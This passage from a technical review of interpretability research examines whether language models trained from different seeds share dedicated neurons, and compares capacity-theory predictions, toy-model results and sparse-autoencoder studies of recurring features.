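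This is weaker evidence of dedication than it seems. A neuron that promotes two unrelated sets of 25 tokens can get the same score as one that promotes a single set of 50. The score can also rise just because a model's vectors have more dimensions, since random cosine similarities shrink and any real alignment stands out more. Suppose a neuron has an extra cosine similarity of 0.2 with 0.1% of tokens and is otherwise randomly aligned. By this reference's own calculation, its score is about 0.9 with 768 dimensions (the width of Pythia-160M) and 29 with 5,120 (the width of Pythia-12B). A randomly aligned neuron scores about zero at both widths. Real token vectors are not random, but some of the growing gap may come from width.

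Image models provide a check that does not depend on width in this way. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. As model size increased, the share of matched neurons that passed rose, while the share of other neurons that passed fell. GPT-5.4 could also predict which new images would activate a neuron, with 79% accuracy where chance is 50%. But using only the top 20 images can miss secondary features that appear only at lower activations.

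One test went beyond the strongest activations. The researchers took a matched neuron from Pythia-6.9B that seemed to respond to JavaScript and used its average activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. The neuron scored 0.98 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. An unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 expected from random selection. The difference is large, but the test compared only one neuron of each kind and didn't cover how they respond outside code.

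The matched neurons also respond to more specialised text in larger models. In Pythia, their strongest activations shifted towards code and mathematics, which make up about 12% and 3% of the tokens, and away from general prose and conversation. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons did not shift in this way. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of text, so a change in the data cannot explain the shift. This is consistent with models representing features in order of importance, with larger models having room for less important ones. A feature can therefore have a recurring neuron without being common across the whole training text.

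### What the capacity theory predicts

Scherlis and colleagues' rule does not by itself predict a falling share. The following calculation, which is this report's own, assumes that the feature of rank r has importance 1/r, that every feature has the same kurtosis k above 3, and that there are more features than the network can use.

A feature gets a full dimension if its importance exceeds the threshold λ, so the first R = 1/λ features do. Those from rank R to rank R(k − 1)/2 share dimensions, and the rest get nothing. Adding up the capacities and setting the total equal to the number of dimensions D gives

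D = R + ∫ [((k − 1)R/r − 2)/(k − 3)] dr, from r = R to r = R(k − 1)/2

D = R × (k − 1) ln((k − 1)/2) / (k − 3)

The share of dimensions that go whole to one feature is therefore

R/D = (k − 3) / [(k − 1) ln((k − 1)/2)]

D does not appear on the right-hand side, so the share is the same at every width. At k = 100 it is about 25%. The assumption that features are plentiful then requires about 12 features per dimension. If importance falls more steeply with rank, the share is larger but still does not depend on width.

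| Kurtosis k | Importance 1/r | Importance 1/r^1.5 | Importance 1/r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 66% | 74% |
| 100 | 25% | 45% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 38% | 52% |

These are shares of dimensions, but the measured shares are of neurons. GPT-2 small and medium both have four MLP neurons per layer for each dimension of their vectors, so converting dimensions to neurons would change the shares but not how the two models compare.

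### Assumptions that would make the share fall

Even if larger models add mostly rarer features, rarity alone is unlikely to explain a large decline in the share. Rarer features would raise the typical kurtosis, k, but the share depends only on the logarithm of k. For the share to fall from 25% to a third of that, k would have to rise from 100 to about 300,000, which corresponds to features present on one token in 300,000.

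A flatter ranking would have a stronger effect. Suppose importance falls as 1/r among the top features but only as 1/r^(2/3) further down. With k = 100, a model whose threshold lies well inside the flatter range would dedicate about 8% of its dimensions to single features, compared with 25% for a model in the steeper range. More features in the flatter range have nearly equal importance, so fewer would stand out enough to get a dimension to themselves. This explanation is consistent with the capacity theory, but it requires a bend in the ranking that nobody has measured.

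Dravid and colleagues instead assume that a feature's isolation score s, which measures how far the feature dominates its best neuron, has no upper limit, whereas capacity stops at 1. If importance is proportional to 1/r^β with β above 1, the most important features keep taking part of the budget as the network grows. The number of features above any fixed score then grows only as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between 2 and about 1.4.

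*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* gives some independent support for a power law. It treats a network's abilities as separate skills that the network learns in order of how often it uses them. The paper sorted a language model's behaviour into skills automatically, and tentatively found that frequency of use roughly follows a power law. But the power law cannot explain why the share falls, because the capacity calculation also assumes one and gives a constant share. The share falls because s has no fixed maximum. If it had one, the number of isolated features would eventually grow in proportion to N again.

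Under the model without a ceiling, the single most important feature in a large network receives between about a third and three fifths of the isolation budget, by this reference's calculation from the same values of β. This is hard to believe of real models, although a weaker benefit from extra isolation might be realistic over a limited range of sizes. The researchers confirmed in a simulation that their matching rule recovers the predicted exponents. But they built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons, so the simulation tests the matching rule and not whether training divides the budget this way.

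The share of matches could also fall while the share of dedicated neurons stays the same, if larger models split features such as French text in more varied ways. The image results count against this as the main explanation. If it were, many unmatched neurons would be dedicated, but GPT-5.4 judged a smaller share of unmatched neurons to be monosemantic in larger models.

### More neurons in a toy model

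The toy networks in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* allow a cleaner comparison because their features stay the same as the number of neurons changes. The networks had to recover 512 features from 64 input numbers, with about eight features present at a time. The researchers called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when they presented each feature alone.

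Wider networks had more monosemantic neurons, in line with the growing number of matches in language models. But the fraction of neurons that were monosemantic was highest when the network had as many neurons as features. In one very monosemantic network with 1,024 neurons, 503 features had one such neuron each and five had two, so only about half the neurons were monosemantic. The fraction fell beyond the peak partly because few features were left without a monosemantic neuron.

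A falling share of recurring neurons in language models could therefore mean that they have more neurons than features. That seems unlikely, because it would contradict the usual explanation for superposition and because the matched neurons in larger models represent increasingly specialised features. The number of features did not grow with width in the toy networks, whereas larger language models probably represent more features. The two results also measure different things, because the toy study did not test whether the same features had their own neurons in other training runs.

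Training length may also matter. When some features were much rarer than others, the widest toy networks kept gaining monosemantic neurons after their loss had stopped visibly improving. The researchers suspect that longer training would have raised the fraction in these networks. The Pythia models all trained on the same number of tokens, so if the same applies to language models, the largest may have had too little training to develop all the dedicated neurons they could support.

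Learning rate is another possible cause. When the average starting bias was zero, toy networks trained at higher learning rates reached the same loss with many more monosemantic neurons. Developers usually train larger language models at lower learning rates, which could explain part of an apparent effect of size.

### Why GPT-2 small has more universal neurons than GPT-2 medium

The cross-family trend is too weak to explain the gap between the two GPT-2 models. GPT-2 medium has 2.67 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small, so exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 would lower the share of universal neurons from 4.16% to between 2.5% and 3.1%, but the observed share is 1.27%. The same exponents would raise the number of universal neurons from about 1,530 to between 2,500 and 3,050, but the number fell. The exponents may not carry over exactly because the studies use different matching rules, but even the direction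 of change differs: the number rises with model size in one study and falls in the other.

Models of the same size can differ just as much, so size alone does not determine the share of universal neurons. Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons and vectors of 768 numbers, like GPT-2 small, but only 1.26% of its neurons are universal. Gurnee and colleagues found that its correlations are distributed almost identically to those of GPT-2 medium, with GPT-2 small as the outlier.

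Several other things differ between these two small models:

- GPT-2 small trained on OpenWebText with 10% dropout, while Pythia-160M trained on the Pile without dropout.
- GPT-2 small learns a vector for each position, while Pythia-160M encodes positions by rotating parts of its queries and keys.
- GPT-2 small uses a context of 1,024 tokens and 32-bit numbers, while Pythia-160M uses 2,048 tokens and 16-bit numbers.

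These differences cannot by themselves explain the gap between GPT-2 small and medium, because the two models share all of these settings. Size may still be responsible, perhaps in combination with one of the settings. Near-duplicate neurons may also contribute, and allowing each neuron only one partner would show how much.

Training length cannot explain the gap, because the Stanford center trained both sizes for 400,000 steps. It could matter in other comparisons, since Nandan and colleagues found that universal neurons appear early in training and keep increasing in number. A more basic problem is that Gurnee and colleagues used only one reference copy for each size. If copy a of GPT-2 small is unusual, averaging over its four partners does not correct for that. Using each of the five copies as the reference in turn would show how much the share varies by chance.

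The PolyPythias would allow a better test because they include ten seeds at each of five sizes. Researchers could apply both matching rules to the same models and see whether the recurring share falls steadily with size when family and training text stay the same. They would still need to account for learning rates, and the largest PolyPythias are far smaller than the 30-billion-parameter models in the cross-family study.

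## Features that recur without a neuron of their own

Counting matched neurons doesn't show what the other 95% or more contain. They could hold different features in each seed, or the same features in different mixtures. The toy models predict only how a network arranges the features it represents, not which ones it learns. If most features recur but in different mixtures, the theory explains the low matching rate well, because only the few features with a dedicated neuron would produce a match. If the features themselves differ, the low rate mostly reflects what each model happened to learn.

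Toy networks trained from different seeds can mix the same features differently in their neurons. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of small autoencoders from different seeds on 64 artificial features, each present 10% of the time. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all the features, but hardly any neuron had a counterpart that mixed them similarly. When the researchers used sparse autoencoders to separate the features, the matching score rose close to its maximum of 1.

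Longon and colleagues repeated this with image classifiers trained from different seeds. Separating the features improved the match in the deep layers of both architectures but worsened it in an intermediate layer of one. The true features of a real network are unknown, so the researchers could not check how the network mixes them. They also acknowledge that the sparse autoencoders may have created some of the similarity. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) shows that superposition also lowers the scores of more flexible comparisons, the standard linear methods, when two systems have identical features.

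### Comparing features instead of neurons

To compare language models in this way, researchers need a list of features that does not depend on single neurons. A sparse autoencoder provides an estimate of one by rewriting a layer's activation vector h:

latents: z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

reconstruction: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The latents far outnumber the entries in h, but nearly all latents are zero on any given token. Each latent has an activation, as a neuron does, and a direction, its column of W_dec. Researchers treat each latent as a candidate feature.

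Changing the language model's seed can change what the model represents, while changing the autoencoder's seed changes only how the autoencoder divides up the same activations. Any disagreement between autoencoders that differ only in their seed is therefore measurement error.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 24,576 latents on every layer of Pythia-160M and of Mamba-130M, a language model that is not a transformer. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation over 1 million tokens with any latent in the comparison set.

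| What differs from the original | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder seed | 0.806 |
| Autoencoder and language model seed | 0.725 |
| Autoencoder and architecture | 0.681 |
| Random autoencoder as a baseline | Below 0.2 |

Retraining the autoencoder on the same language model lowers the average from 1 to 0.806. Changing the language model's seed as well lowers it by only another 0.081. About 70% of the shortfall from 1 in the model-seed comparison would therefore appear even if the two language models were identical.

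Neurons matched much less closely than latents between Pythia and Mamba. Their best correlations averaged 0.291, and fewer than 15% exceeded 0.4, whereas over 55% of latents exceeded 0.7. This comparison is partly unfair because Mamba has no close equivalent of MLP neurons. But few neurons in Pythia-160M are universal across seeds either, so latents probably also match better than neurons between seeds. This suggests that many features recur without a matching neuron.

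The average may overstate how similar the models are, because the best-matched latents tend to be the simplest. Correlations near 1 mostly came from latents that respond to a single token, and latents that GPT-4o rated as more complex matched less well. Wang and colleagues point out that two latents can respond to the same complex theme but differ in how strongly they respond to each example, which lowers their correlation. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing from the other model.

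In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether matched features also have similar relations to each other. They paired latents from two models by activation correlation, then compared the latents' directions. One of their measures, SVCCA, finds combinations of dimensions in each model that vary together across the pairs and averages their correlations. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features in one model with those in the other, gave only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost zero.

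These scores cover only a selected minority of pairs, typically about 20%. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs with no shared word among their top five tokens, and duplicates. They also matched the latents on only 22,500 to 30,000 tokens, so a feature present on 0.1% of tokens would have appeared 20 to 30 times. The study is good evidence that some common features are arranged alike in different models, but it can't show whether the rest are.

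### When the autoencoder's seed changes the features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the autoencoder's seed. An algorithm then paired the latents one to one to maximise their total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its input and output weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of latents qualified, and only 30% did in a larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B.

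Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest match in the other run responded to something else. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any other run. The overlap decreased with more latents and increased with longer training.

Other setups give very different figures. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents had a unique match between autoencoders trained on the same model, which is about as low as the share of neurons that recur across language models. The paper attributes this to large dictionaries, but its autoencoders had eight latents per dimension and the Llama autoencoder that reached 30% had 32, so something else in the training probably matters more. *Position* (2025) reports an average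 similarity of 0.80 between runs with suitable design choices. A low matching rate for latents is therefore no better evidence of different features than a low matching rate for neurons.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to study the latents that fail to reappear from run to run. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents rarely recurred individually, but the subspace they spanned in one run closely matched the one they spanned in another.

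Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They placed 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the first group almost perfectly from every seed. The autoencoders also found the plane, but divided it differently with each seed, and its latents reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Some apparent differences between runs are therefore different descriptions of the same content, although the researchers do not claim this explains every unstable latent.

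Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Removing stable latents raised the language model's loss more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger unstable group has about 1.6 times as many activations in total as the stable group, so the lower frequency of unstable latents can't explain the difference.

This should not be counted as support for the density and importance predictions, because all 96 autoencoders were applied to the same language model, which has only one arrangement of features. An autoencoder also has a limited number of latents, and its loss rises more when it misrepresents frequent, strong features. This could lead autoencoders to learn those features consistently, however the language model arranges them. The link with frequency isn't uniform either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, states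 that frequent, clear features tend to be stable, but Paulo and Belrose found many unshared latents that were more active than shared ones.

Whether a latent reappears across seeds is still a better test than whether it has a convincing description. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents could still score highly on interpretability, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Shi and colleagues cite a similar finding that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

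### Mixtures that recur

A match is good evidence of a dedicated neuron only if mixtures rarely recur. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, found evidence that some do recur. They searched Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, models from different families with different training data, for pairs of latents whose directions overlap (cosine similarity above 0.4) but whose descriptions have unrelated meanings. Random directions in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so overlaps this large are not random noise.

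Some of the pairs appeared in both models, such as the pairing of places with data types in programming languages. Two language models served as judges for 459,229 of these shared pairs, and at least one judge rated the link plausible in only 27.7% of them. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini compared overlapping pairs with pairs that overlapped much less but had equally dissimilar descriptions. It judged the pair with more overlap to be more closely related 64.3% of the time, against 50% by chance.

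The researchers also tested whether the overlaps extend to larger models. They strengthened one feature, through the model's activations or its prompt, and checked whether words tied to the other feature became more likely. In the prompt experiments, place names entered Llama-3.1-70B's top 30 predictions 28.2% of the time with strongly overlapping features and 24.5% with random ones. Several other kinds of feature showed no clear transfer. For numbers, strongly overlapping features did worse than random ones even in GPT-2 small, where the researchers had found the overlaps.

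The matching across models was also loose, because it relied on similar descriptions. Each model may have many latents for places and many for data types, and a different pair may overlap in each model. Gong and colleagues' results support the claim that superposition is not entirely random, which is weaker than the statement on their conference poster that it is "NOT random". The results count against incidental polysemanticity as a complete explanation, but many of the mixtures could still be due to chance.

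If some mixtures of features are even modestly more likely than others, a neuron's recurrence is weaker evidence that it is dedicated to one feature. The 1 in 500 chance that a given pair recurs in another GPT-2 medium assumes that any of 10,000 features can share a neuron with any other. Suppose instead that the data limits each feature to 50 likely partners. That leaves only 250,000 possible pairs, and by the same calculation a given pair recurs in one other model with a probability of about 32%, and in all four with a probability of about 1%. This is close to the 1.3% of neurons that are universal, so a network made up entirely of such pairs could produce the observed share with no dedicated neurons.

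This extreme case is unlikely, since many universal neurons seem to respond to one recognisable property. The calculation also puts an upper limit on how strongly the data can determine the mixtures. If each feature had 20 likely partners, about 15% of pairs would recur in all four models, far more than the observed share.

Two directions can also overlap through tiny contributions from hundreds of neurons, so an overlap does not show that two features rely heavily on the same neuron. Gong and colleagues studied neurons too, but only within each model, so they did not test whether two features that share a neuron in one model also share the matching neuron in another.

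### Neurons that might compute relations

Some mixtures may recur because features that seldom occur together can share a neuron with little interference, as the toy models suggest. Claflin (2026) proposes a different cause in *Feature Integration Spaces*. A neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may be computing something about their relation, such as "fashionable", instead of storing two unrelated features. Such a neuron could recur because the same relation is useful in every model, and it would look polysemantic to anyone who listed its inputs separately.

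Sharing to save space should favour features that rarely appear together, whereas a relation is only worth computing for features that do appear together. Counting how often the features in a recurring mixture co-occur would therefore help to distinguish the two explanations. One of Gong and colleagues' examples involves Beethoven and frustration, which they suggest may be linked in texts about the composer's deafness. That would fit Claflin's proposal better, although the link is only a guess.

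Claflin's own evidence is indirect. Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, together with two components that correct its errors. One adds up weighted latents and the other uses products of latents, so only the second can represent how two features interact. Together, the two components reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3%.

Most of the benefit came from the sums. Claflin also measured how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. The sums alone reduced this error by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. In another experiment, changing one learned component affected formal and emotional words in a way that formality and emotion did not explain separately (p = 0.027), but Claflin had picked this component from 7,500 for its sensitivity to these properties. The paper does not examine individual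 neurons and leaves comparisons between models to future work, so the proposal remains a hypothesis about why mixtures might recur.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would identify features that recur across language model seeds, then check which of them have their own neuron. Wang and colleagues found recurring features by comparing two Pythia seeds. But they trained their autoencoders on the model's main vector, whose entries are not MLP neurons, so their results cannot show which of these features have their own neuron.

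The five Stanford copies of GPT-2 small would be suitable for the whole experiment:

1. Train several sparse autoencoders on the MLP neurons' activations in each copy, and keep only the latents that reappear in nearly every run on that copy. This prevents the autoencoder's seed from passing for a difference between language models.
2. Match these latents across copies by their activations on the same text. Their directions are not comparable, because the neurons are in a different order in each copy.
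3. Count how often each matched feature is present, and measure how much the loss rises per occurrence when its direction is removed from the activations.
4. Measure how much of the feature's direction lies on its largest neuron, and how much of that neuron's variance the feature explains. Both are necessary, because a feature can sit on a single neuron that also carries ten others.

Comparing features with the same effect per occurrence would then test the density prediction, and comparing equally frequent features would test the importance prediction.

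The experiment would also show how much chance affects which features get their own neuron. Suppose each of the five copies has dedicated neurons for half of the recurring features. If that half were random and independent in each copy, about 3% of the features would have a dedicated neuron in all five, compared with 50% if the data fully determined which features got one.

The main difficulty is that autoencoders find frequent, influential features more reliably, so the list would omit many of the rare features that the theory predicts will be in superposition. Researchers could partly correct for this by adding predefined features, such as languages, letters and parts of speech, and locating them with probes. They should also repeat the analysis with autoencoders of several sizes, because the same neuron could look dedicated in one analysis and shared in another. For example, a small autoencoder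 may have a single latent for French text where a larger one has separate latents for French verbs and nouns.
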